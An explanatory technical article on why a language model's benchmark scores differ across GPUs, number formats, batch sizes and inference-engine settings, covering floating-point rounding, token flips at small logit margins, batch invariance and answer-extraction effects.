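# Why the same language model scores differently on different GPUs, precisions and batches, and how to compare such scores fairly

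## How a language model is run and scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every fragment that could come next. It produces sentences by repeating that step. The model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and running it takes billions of multiplications and additions, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

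A model's accuracy often changes from run to run even though its file stays the same. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a mathematics contest under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. The runs differed only in their *configuration*, which means everything about a run except the model and the questions: GPU type and count, number format, batch size, software and settings.

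### One question, from prompt to score

GSM8K is a benchmark whose test set holds 1,319 grade-school math questions. In a problem of this style, a baker fills three trays with six rolls each, and the model must work out the total number of rolls. The reference answer is 18. *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to the widely used open-source evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness, describes the stages of processing such a question. A template turns the question into a prompt, the model returns a response, a filter extracts the answer from the response, and a scorer compares that answer with the reference.

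A tokenizer first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The *inference engine*, the software that loads the model and generates text (commonly vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp), then works in two phases. During *prefill*, it processes the prompt's tokens together, in one pass or a few large chunks. During *decode*, it generates the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to compute the next. It keeps intermediate results for every earlier token (the "keys" and "values") in a *KV cache* in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

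Engines also use *batching*, running several requests through the model together because a single request leaves much of a GPU idle. The other requests in a batch contribute no data to a reply. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that they can affect it only by changing how the GPU groups its additions. An engine without this effect is called *batch-invariant*.

At each step the model outputs a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Token *i* gets probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit and *T* the *temperature*. An engine that samples draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In *greedy decoding*, the engine always picks the token with the highest logit. Users request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero, which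 engines handle as a special case because the formula would divide by zero.

Greedy decoding is deterministic as long as the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all stay fixed, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) states. Some released models sample by default, or track several candidate replies at once. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, had to override those defaults to get greedy decoding.

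The model might answer the question about the baker's rolls with "Each tray holds 6 rolls, so 3 × 6 = 18. The answer is 18." The evaluation program then has to extract the 18, and the rule it uses can greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated replies to all 1,319 GSM8K questions once and applied three extraction rules to the same text. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. The replies were identical in all three cases, so numerical noise did not cause the 36-point spread, though someone comparing two published scores could easily think it did.

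The program marks each question right or wrong and averages the marks, so one question changes the score by about 0.08 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.3 on a 30-problem contest.

### Scoring multiple-choice questions by likelihood

On multiple-choice benchmarks, a model can be scored without generating any text. The engine takes the question followed by each answer option in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens. As NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes, the option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. The method suits base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may not answer in the required format. It is biased against long options, because every extra token adds a zero or negative term to the sum. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* lists corrections for this,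 including one that accounts for the option's length in tokens.

A rounding difference is less likely to change the result here than in a generated reply. The text of every option is fixed beforehand, so a small numerical change matters only if the sums of two options are nearly tied. In a generated reply, each chosen token becomes input for all the later ones, so one different token can change the rest of the text.

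The two methods can give similar scores or very different ones. Verma tested one model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test across 57 subjects. The model scored 77.20% with generated answers and no solved examples in the prompt, 75.20% with generated answers and five examples, and 75.80% with likelihood scoring and five examples. A fourth setup scored only the answer letter, at the first position after a chat-style prompt, and gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model did not reliably put the letter at that position, so the low score reflected a mismatch between prompt and scoring method rather than less knowledge.

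### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. An ordinary value equals ±1.fraction × 2^exponent, where 1.fraction is written in binary. The exponent bits set the range and the fraction bits set the precision.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
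| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 0.0078 |

BF16 has the same exponent field as FP32 and so roughly the same range, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but it carries only two to three decimal digits. FP16 is finer and stops at 65,504. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats round to exactly 1. (Quantisation goes further and uses 8 bits or 4, usually for the weights themselves, and thereby changes the model as well as the arithmetic.)

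Rounding also happens after additions, so the order of a sum can change its result. Another example from Yuan and colleagues adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart, so any result less than half that distance (about 0.0039) above 1 rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 therefore gives 1, while adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0078125.

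- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Then 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which is past the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Starting from 1: 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

The exact sum is 1.0043, so one order gives a total that is too low and the other a total that is too high. BF16 also stores 0.0016 and 0.0027 only approximately, but those errors are too small to change either total. In FP32 both orders give the same bits, but other sums can still depend on order: 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last bit. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102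 different totals, all very close to the true sum of zero.

Under the IEEE (2019) floating-point standard, the inputs, the sequence of operations and the destination formats determine each result uniquely, but the programmer chooses the sequence. An NVIDIA white paper on its GPUs gives the example of a dot product of two four-element vectors. A simple loop adds the four products one after another, while a parallel version adds them in two pairs and then adds the two subtotals. Each method gives the same answer on any machine that follows the standard, but the two methods' answers may differ. Some programs also fuse each multiplication with the addition after it and round once instead of twice, which can also change the result.

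A language model consists largely of such dot products, often thousands of terms long. The GPU programs that compute them, called *kernels*, split the terms among many processing units and then combine the partial sums in an order called the *reduction order*. Many kernels multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running total in FP32, so a real sum usually loses less precision than the one in the worked example. These kernels round the total to BF16 when they write it out, and the next layer uses the rounded value.

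### Four meanings of "the same result"

Two runs of one model on one benchmark can match at four levels:

- *Identical logit bits*: every logit at every step is the same down to the last bit.
- *Identical tokens*: the runs produce the same text.
- *Identical final answers*: the extracted answers agree, whatever the wording around them.
- *Identical score*: accuracy over the whole benchmark is the same.

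With greedy decoding and the same scoring rules, a match at one level guarantees a match at every level further down the list, but not at the levels above it. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the consistency of text and answers separately over ten runs at temperature zero, on models that are now old. GPT-4o didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any of 250 questions about humorous edits of band and film names, but its extracted answer was the same all ten times for 95.2% of them. Results were less consistent on college mathematics. Of 100 questions, 44 were answered correctly in every run and 88 in at least one, so 44 switched between right and wrong even though nobody had deliberately changed anything between runs.

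A model's average score can stay almost the same while its individual outputs change. Verma compared runs with and without prefix caching, a feature that reuses the KV cache when prompts begin alike, on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the text differed on 46.9% of questions. About 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Whether such compensating errors are acceptable depends on what the score is for. A leaderboard reader can tolerate changed wording, but someone looking for a bug may need bit-identical results.

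### Repeating a run and changing the configuration

"Reproducible" has a second ambiguity. It can mean that one configuration gives the same result twice, or that two configurations give the same result as each other. There is much better evidence for the first. Thinking Machines multiplied the same pair of BF16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. The audio study ran its full pipeline twice, one item at a time on an NVIDIA A100, and got identical logits for every model, but it limits the claim to GPUs of the same type. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, even with the right settings, the engine offers reproducibility only on the same hardware and the same software version. In CUB, NVIDIA's library of GPU routines, programmers can choose whether a summation comes with no guarantee, a guarantee of the same bits on every run on one GPU, or a guarantee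 of the same bits on different GPUs.

A run can be reproducible even if repeating a prompt within it gives different outputs. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested how well models use software tools in Polish, reran one of its experiments and reproduced all 80 sequences of steps exactly, even with a different GPU driver. But when a prompt occurred twice within a run, the raw outputs matched in only 100 of 180 pairs. The study's tentative explanation is that the output depended on where in the run the engine reached the prompt.

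Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism strictly enough to cover this case. With the model, number formats and platform fixed, they call an engine deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and sampler state always get bit-identical logits at every output position that both reach, even if the other requests in the batch, the scheduling and the cache contents differ. The definition does not require different platforms to agree or the output to be correct, but it is a much harder test than rerunning an offline job with its requests in the same order. On a shared server, other people's traffic helps to determine the batch, so a user who sends a prompt twice may not be repeating the same calculation. Atil and colleagues suspected that something like this explained their own results but could not check, because they did not control the servers. When they ran one of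 the smaller models on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared.

Fixing the random seed helps with neither kind of reproducibility under greedy decoding. A seed sets the starting point of the pseudorandom number generator that an engine uses to sample tokens, and greedy decoding does not sample. The seed also does not control which requests share a batch or make two GPU models add numbers in the same order. Atil and colleagues had fixed the seed in all their runs. PyTorch, the library underneath many inference engines, has a separate switch that restricts it to deterministic algorithms. The switch does affect the arithmetic, but Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still vary with it on.

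## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Two configurations that add the same numbers in different orders often produce slightly different logits. Greedy decoding usually still picks the same token, because it takes the token with the highest logit, and that logit is normally well above the rest. Occasionally the top two logits are nearly equal, and a tiny difference can change which token is picked.

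Most of the error enters when kernels round their FP32 results to 16 bits, according to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), which examined the machine instructions of the main kernels on an NVIDIA A100.

A rounding error then either dies out or grows as it passes through the layers. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shifted the numerical input of Llama 3.1 8B by tiny amounts in FP32 and tracked the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Rounding absorbed most shifts, but a few grew into sudden jumps. They also built an artificial near-tie between two tokens and moved the input around it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points.

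### When a token flips

The *margin* at a step is the difference between the highest and second-highest logit. Suppose one configuration gives token *a* the highest logit and token *b* the second-highest, with margin *m*. A second configuration shifts the two logits by *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ, so the gap between them becomes *m* + *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ. Token *b* overtakes when that gap turns negative:

*d*ᵦ − *d*ₐ > *m*

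A rounding difference changes the chosen token only if it lowers the leading token's logit relative to another token's by more than the original gap between them. Shifting both logits equally or widening the gap doesn't change the choice. A *token flip* is a step at which two configurations choose different tokens after identical text.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, prove the general case: the top token is displaced exactly when the logit of some other token in the vocabulary rises relative to its own by more than the original gap between them. If two logits tie exactly, the engine's tie-breaking rule decides. In practice, the new top token is usually the former runner-up. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared requests run in a batch with a batch-invariant reference. In four Llama and Qwen models, the two tokens involved were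 the top two candidates in 94% to 99% of flips. In a fifth model, trained for long reasoning, the figure was only 70%.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities for one case in which the most likely token changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Under softmax, the gap between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. That gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would account for the whole change.

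The margin can be the same size in both runs even when the top two tokens swap places. *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) traced a lost answer from a 4-billion-parameter model to a step where this happened, with a margin of 0.0625 in each run. The gap between the two tokens had therefore shifted by 0.125, twice the original margin.

The flip condition also gives a safety rule. If no logit moves by more than *ε* between two configurations, the gap between the leader and a rival shrinks by at most 2*ε*, which happens when the leader falls by *ε* and the rival rises by *ε*. A step with a margin above 2*ε* therefore cannot flip. With *ε* = 0.125, every margin above 0.25 is safe. Du and colleagues point out that the rule is conservative, because the largest shift in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens rarely falls on one of the top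 two.

The rule can fail if *ε* is too low, and a sample used to estimate it may miss the largest shift. On calibration prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Chu and colleagues measured shifts of up to 0.91, which puts the safe margin at about 1.8. They rechecked every step with a margin below 2.0, but 1.7% of the generated sequences still differed from the reference.

### How small the margin has to be

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fed fixed stretches of text to Qwen2.5-0.5B and recorded its logits at 32,640 positions, first with each sequence alone and then in a batch of 32. In FP16, the top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 positions (4.3%) with a margin below 0.05. No top token changed when they ran every sequence alone a second time, so they could attribute the 62 changes to batching.

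Even among these near-ties, only 4.4% flipped. About half of the gaps did not change in the 16-bit formats, and a change that widens the gap doesn't cause a flip.

The paper then repeats the comparison in three number formats on an NVIDIA L4 GPU. The figures are changes in the gap itself, so they can be compared with the margin without doubling.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Smallest non-zero change | Standard deviation | 99.9th percentile | Flips in 32,640 positions |
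|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000010 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078125 | 0.0105 | 0.046875 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 0.375 | 320 |

The FP16 count is 45 here and 62 in the first experiment. The first experiment appears to have run on an older T4, based on the largest gap changes the paper reports for its two GPU models.

Each extra fraction bit halves the step between neighbouring numbers. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, so its steps should be 2³ = 8 times smaller. FP32 has thirteen more than FP16, so its steps should be 2¹³ = 8,192 times smaller. The smallest non-zero logit changes match both factors, almost by definition, since a stored logit cannot change by less than one step of its format.

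The 99.9th percentile is a better test. It also falls by a factor of 8 from BF16 to FP16, but by a factor of only about 850 from FP16 to FP32. According to the paper, rounding to the format's own grid dominates the error in the 16-bit formats, whereas FP32's grid is fine enough that error from earlier calculations is noticeable. The paper concludes that bit counts can be used to convert a margin measured in one format to another. Its data support this for the two 16-bit formats, but dividing FP16 noise by 8,192 would underestimate FP32 noise roughly tenfold.

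These measurements come from prefill on a small model, which processed whole sequences of fixed text at once, whereas decode uses matrices of other shapes and often other kernels. On the one model where both phases were compared, the 99.9th percentile was the same, but there were too few flips to compare flip rates. The rates also depend on the shape of the input, and at a sequence length of 512, batching changed nothing.

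Tests on generated text also show that outputs diverge where the margin is small. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) had a 0.6-billion-parameter model write up to 128 tokens in BF16, one at a time. They then repeated the run with padded prompts, batches of four, and speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Across the three variants, there were 296 points where the text first departed from the original, and the original run's margin was 0.375 or less at all of them. Only 10.9% of all positions had a margin that small. At 39% of the departures, the original run had an exact tie.

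The margin is a much better guide to whether the output will change than the size of the numerical difference is. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 prompts and traced the difference through all 22 layers of a small model. The internal difference was about as large when the output stayed the same as when it changed, but the average margin was 5.7 for unchanged outputs and 0.04 for changed ones.

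### What token probabilities add

Comparing only the generated text misses variation too small to change the chosen token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, instead recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, on three NVIDIA GPU types and one from Huawei. They batched each test question with randomly chosen other questions and repeated this 50 times per setting. They counted only the steps before any run diverged, so that the preceding text was identical in every comparison.

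About 90% of the probabilities hardly moved, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation was large for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny for those near 0 or 1. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the pattern comes from softmax. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the change in the gap. A gap change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but 99% only to 99.1%.

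A large change in probability does not necessarily cause a flip. If one token has a probability of 80% and its only rival has 20%, the margin is ln 4, or about 1.4, which is far larger than the BF16 gap changes in the table above. Rounding can still shift the probability by a couple of percentage points, which affects sampling but not greedy decoding.

The variation was similar in size across the four models and GPU types, and across four Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that some models' benchmark scores are less stable because their answers are longer or contain more uncertain steps, not because their arithmetic is noisier. They also suggest using the probabilities from a single run to estimate how susceptible a model is to this variation. Khan and R's results support that idea. If one picks a position that flipped and one that did not, the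 flipped one has the smaller margin about 99% of the time. That figure comes from a single small model on one GPU. Fu and colleagues did not test models split over several GPUs.

### One flip changes everything after it

After a flip, the two runs do different calculations because every later step starts from different text. Chu and colleagues observed this in the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B. In the last layer, the keys and values of the two runs differed by a small, steady amount until the first flip, when the difference jumped more than fortyfold. Because the difference was steady before the flip, the result suggests that rounding errors do not accumulate from token to token. A late step seems no more likely to flip than an early one with the same margin.

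Longer answers are more likely to contain a flip because they have more steps. If each step flips with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Chu and colleagues found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of decode steps in five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, counting only steps before the first flip. At 0.3%, the chance of at least one flip in 300 tokens is 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%.

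| Tokens generated | Chance of a flip at *p* = 0.3% | Chance of a flip at *p* = 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 12% |
| 100 | 26% | 73% |
| 300 | 59% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that every step carries the same risk and that steps do not influence each other. Near-ties are common where several wordings would fit and rare in the middle of a word, and some kinds of prompt produce more of them. In Khan and R's test of speculative decoding, 41% of the outputs changed on grade-school math and 81% on easy science questions. Such differences between prompts tend to make the real share of changed outputs lower than the formula's figure, because a risky prompt may lead to several potential flips, but its output counts as changed only once.

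The formula is reasonably accurate over short distances. Across all of Khan and R's prompts, 32% of the outputs had diverged by token 64. At a constant risk, 54% would have diverged by token 128. The observed figure was 60%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 67.5%.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, are therefore the most vulnerable. The model whose contest accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points in Yuan and colleagues' test was a reasoning model allowed to write up to 32,768 tokens. A conventional model of similar size, limited to 2,048 tokens, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on the same contest. The length of the reasoning model's answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 211 for the conventional model. On a set of 500 math problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 answers diverged at some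 point.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models, so length may not be the whole explanation, though it is probably most of it. On the same 500-problem benchmark, Chu and colleagues measured flip rates of 1.16% per step for that reasoning model and 0.67% for the conventional one, less than a twofold difference.

Likelihood-scored multiple choice avoids the cascade because the model never reads its own output and a near-tie can occur only once per question. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) recommends this method partly because its scores are deterministic. Sampling doesn't make the scores vary, but a different batch or GPU can still change the last digits of a sum.

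Scores on multiple-choice tests tend to change little. *Dating the Model* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with eight batch sizes, three number formats and three GPU models, changing one factor at a time. For each factor, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.48% and 0.61% of its mean. Shuffling the answer options had a slightly larger effect, at 0.75%. The scores are stable partly because MMLU has thousands of questions, so changes in opposite directions largely cancel. They cancel much less in a 30-problem contest.

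### Why the answer often survives

When two continuations nearly tie, both are often about equally suitable. The flips Khan and R list include "is" versus "changes", a comma versus "and", and "1" versus "six". In the question about the baker's rolls, one run might begin "Each tray holds 6 rolls" and another "There are 3 trays", but both would go on to multiply 3 by 6, and the scorer checks only the final answer, 18. A flip that comes after the model has worked out the answer is even less likely to change it.

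Khan and R tested whether changes in the text also changed the answer on multiple-choice science questions. In 192 cases the text changed and both versions named an option, but the option differed in only 2. The model was small, and although its answers rarely changed, it chose correctly only about a third of the time.

Code shows a similar pattern. Du and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running the code. The model produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 on 26.2% of the problems, but the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%. It solves about half of the problems, so the matching results include both passes and failures.

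Answers are less stable when the model is bad at the task. On 100 grade-school math questions, a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave identical text in both formats for 41% and the same final number for 58%, so only 17 of the 59 texts that changed kept their answer. This model solved about 2% of such questions in another of the study's tests, and a model that is close to guessing has no correct answer to reach again once its text changes. The 3-billion-parameter model that was stable on code switched between right and wrong on 19% of the math questions, where its accuracy was below 30%.

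The effect of a flip also depends on which token changes. A different conjunction may not affect the calculation, but a wrong digit is carried into the next line of working. Du and colleagues found that digits were over-represented among flipped tokens by a factor of eight.

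## Batch size, batch companions and sample order

A kernel's reduction order depends on the shape of the matrices it receives, and the batch sets part of that shape. If an engine runs 32 requests together instead of one, the matrices have more rows, and the kernels may group their additions differently even though the model, prompt and number format stay the same.

### From batch shape to reduction order

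A GPU has many parallel cores (more than 100 on NVIDIA's data-centre models), and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. Thinking Machines described how this affects the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, a rescaling step called RMSNorm, and attention.

In a matrix multiplication, each token in the batch is one row of the input. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles, and one core computes each tile, working out every dot product in it from start to finish. Suppose the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and each tile is 128 by 128. With 512 tokens, the output has 4 × 32 = 128 tiles, enough to occupy most GPUs. With one token it has only 32, so most of the cores would be idle. The kernel can then use *split-K*, which divides each sum among several cores. Four cores might each add up 1,024 of the 4,096 products,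 and a last step would add the four subtotals. The same token's result can therefore differ between the two batches, because grouping the products differently can change the rounding.

Batch size can also change which hardware instruction a GPU uses. GPUs have circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and instructions for different block sizes may add the products in different orders. For a single token, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

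Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, even though each calculation gives the same result every time it runs. The example exaggerates the problem because its terms are huge and largely cancel out.

RMSNorm divides each token's internal values by the square root of their mean square, so it must add thousands of squares per token. Each core handles whole tokens by itself when there are many tokens, but several cores may share one token's sum when there are few, which changes how the squares are grouped when they are added.

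Attention combines a new token with the stored keys and values of all earlier ones (the KV cache), so its sums get longer as the reply grows. During decode, each request has only one new token, so the kernel often has to divide the KV cache among cores to keep them busy. With 1,000 stored tokens and four splits, each core handles 250. A larger batch gives the cores more work, so the kernel may switch to two splits of 500.

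A request's position within the batch usually makes no difference as long as the shape stays fixed. According to *LLM-42*, the standard matrix multiplication in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and the default RMSNorm kernels in vLLM and SGLang give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, though the result can change with batch size. Thinking Machines mention one exception, a matrix multiplication method called stream-K, which splits the sums differently for different tiles.

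### Why a server's answers vary

A common explanation for varying answers is that GPU threads can finish in a different order on each run, even when the input is identical. Some GPU programs let each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an *atomic add*, so the order of addition can change too.

Thinking Machines argued that this is not the main cause on servers, because a language model's forward pass (one trip of the input through all the layers) typically contains no atomic adds. The same batch gives the same bits every time, but batch size changes with the number of people using the server. The argument also applies to servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopted the same explanation for the SGLang engine.

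To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same.

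That last result is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation. It doesn't by itself rule out races, because replacing the kernels would also have removed any that had races. The evidence against races is the absence of atomic adds and the matrix multiplication that gave identical bits a thousand times.

A batch size of 1 does not guarantee repeatability. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt repeatedly through Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100, with nothing else in the batch, and three runs of the ordinary setup gave three different texts. They traced the problem to the attention kernel that PyTorch had selected by default from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. In one case, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280 and the top two tokens swapped places. With that kernel disabled, all repeats matched to the last bit. The test did not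 establish what happens inside the kernel.

Varying server load can change benchmark scores noticeably. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) scored the same instruction on the same questions in several runs while the load varied. On tasks with short answers, the largest difference between any two runs was 0.7% to 1.5% of the marks. On GSM8K, which needs longer replies, it was 9.8%, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. Accuracy still varied when all the questions were submitted in one batch on a different type of GPU, with three repeats giving 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%.

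An engine may split the same questions into different batches on each run, even when nobody else is using it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take text and images, explains that vLLM sets the size of its KV cache from the GPU memory free at start-up. The cache limits how many requests can run together, so the batches vary between runs. The study repeated one condition three times with everything else fixed, and one or two items changed each time. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.3584, 0.3553 and 0.3573. The study treats any difference below 0.005 as noise.

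### What the order of the questions changes

The order of the questions matters because it determines which questions share a batch. A simple evaluation program arranges each batch as a table with one row per question and pads the shorter rows to match the longest. A mask stops the model from processing the padding as text, but the padding still changes the table's shape, which may change the reduction order.

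In this example, eight questions, A to H, have lengths of 40, 55, 60, 90, 100, 120, 150 and 200 tokens, and the batch size is three. The table shows the batches for two sample orders, with each batch's number of rows and padded length.

| Order | First batch | Second batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H | A, B, C: 3 × 60 | D, E, F: 3 × 120 | G, H: 2 × 200 |
| C H E A G D F B | C, H, E: 3 × 200 | A, G, D: 3 × 150 | F, B: 2 × 120 |

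Every question ends up in a batch of a different shape. Question A has 20 tokens of padding in the first order and 110 in the second. Question F has none in either, but it moves from a full batch of three to the leftover batch of two. The second order also wastes more computation, since it has 475 padding tokens compared with 125 in the first.

To avoid that waste, lm-evaluation-harness sorts the questions by length, longest first. Both orders in the example would then give the same batches: (H, G, F), (E, D, C) and (B, A). Shuffling the file could change the batches only by reordering questions of equal length. Leaving out a question can still change almost every batch. Without H, the batches become (G, F, E), (D, C, B) and (A), so a model's score on a subset of a benchmark may differ from its score on the same questions in the full run.

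Engines such as vLLM don't need this padding, because they can join the requests end to end. But the number of tokens in each step still depends on the companions, so most matrix multiplications still change shape. These engines also form a new batch at every step, adding requests as others finish. If a token flip makes one reply shorter, the replies still running get different companions from then on.

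Many users never choose a batch size. The documentation for *lm-eval 0.4.12*, a 2026 version of the harness, describes an "auto" setting that finds the largest batch that fits on the device, and a further option that recalculates it periodically as the questions get shorter. The evaluation code in Oumi, an open-source platform for building and testing models, uses "auto" whenever the user gives no number. The same command can therefore produce a larger batch on an 80-gigabyte GPU than on a 24-gigabyte one, so an apparent difference between two GPU models may be partly due to batch size.

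Reordering the solved examples or answer options inside a prompt, unlike reordering the questions, changes the text the model receives, so its answer could change even with exact arithmetic. Such changes can have far larger effects than rounding. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples and found that MMLU scores could vary by up to 23% in either direction.

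### Shuffling the companions

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of batch companions directly. They kept one target question and the batch size fixed, drew the other questions in the batch at random, and repeated this ten times. They tested several models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with batch sizes from 1 to 16 and replies of 500 tokens. The ten runs for each combination of target, model, GPU and batch size give 45 pairs to compare, and there were 1,316 combinations on single GPUs.

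With ordinary padded batches, the target's text matched in 52.59% of the pairs, ranging from 40.4% for Gemma 3 4B to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B on the same type of GPU. These averages include batches of one, which have no companions to change, so agreement in batches of two or more was lower. Under a stricter standard, which required the 20 highest logits at every step to match to the last bit, 35.93% of pairs matched.

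The researchers then padded every question to a fixed length, so the batch's shape stayed the same whichever companions they drew, and all pairs matched. The companions' text still varied, so its content can't have caused the earlier mismatches.

Differences in the text often don't change the final answer, as with other token flips. In a separate check of 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function, two of the calls (about 1%) changed with the batch shape, but a wrong function call can matter more than a reworded sentence.

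### Chunked prefill, cached prefixes and expert routing

Two common speed optimisations also change the shape of the calculation, even for a request that runs alone. Chunked prefill breaks a long prompt into pieces so that other requests don't have to wait for all of it, and the size of the pieces can depend on the load. With prefix caching, the engine reuses stored results for the start of the prompt, so it has fewer new tokens to process.

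A cached prefix can change how an attention kernel groups the terms of a sum. In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens needs four blocks for 128 tokens. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48. The same 128 terms then fall into five groups instead of four.

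Qin and colleagues tested how often such changes alter the logits. They ran two models in BF16 on an NVIDIA H200, using the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, and counted how often all the next-token logits were bit-identical. In the third test, they computed the logits for the same text once by decode and once by prefill.

| What changed | vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Gemma 3 4B |
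|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and order | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 156 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Size of prefill chunks | 49 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Prefill instead of decode | 53 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
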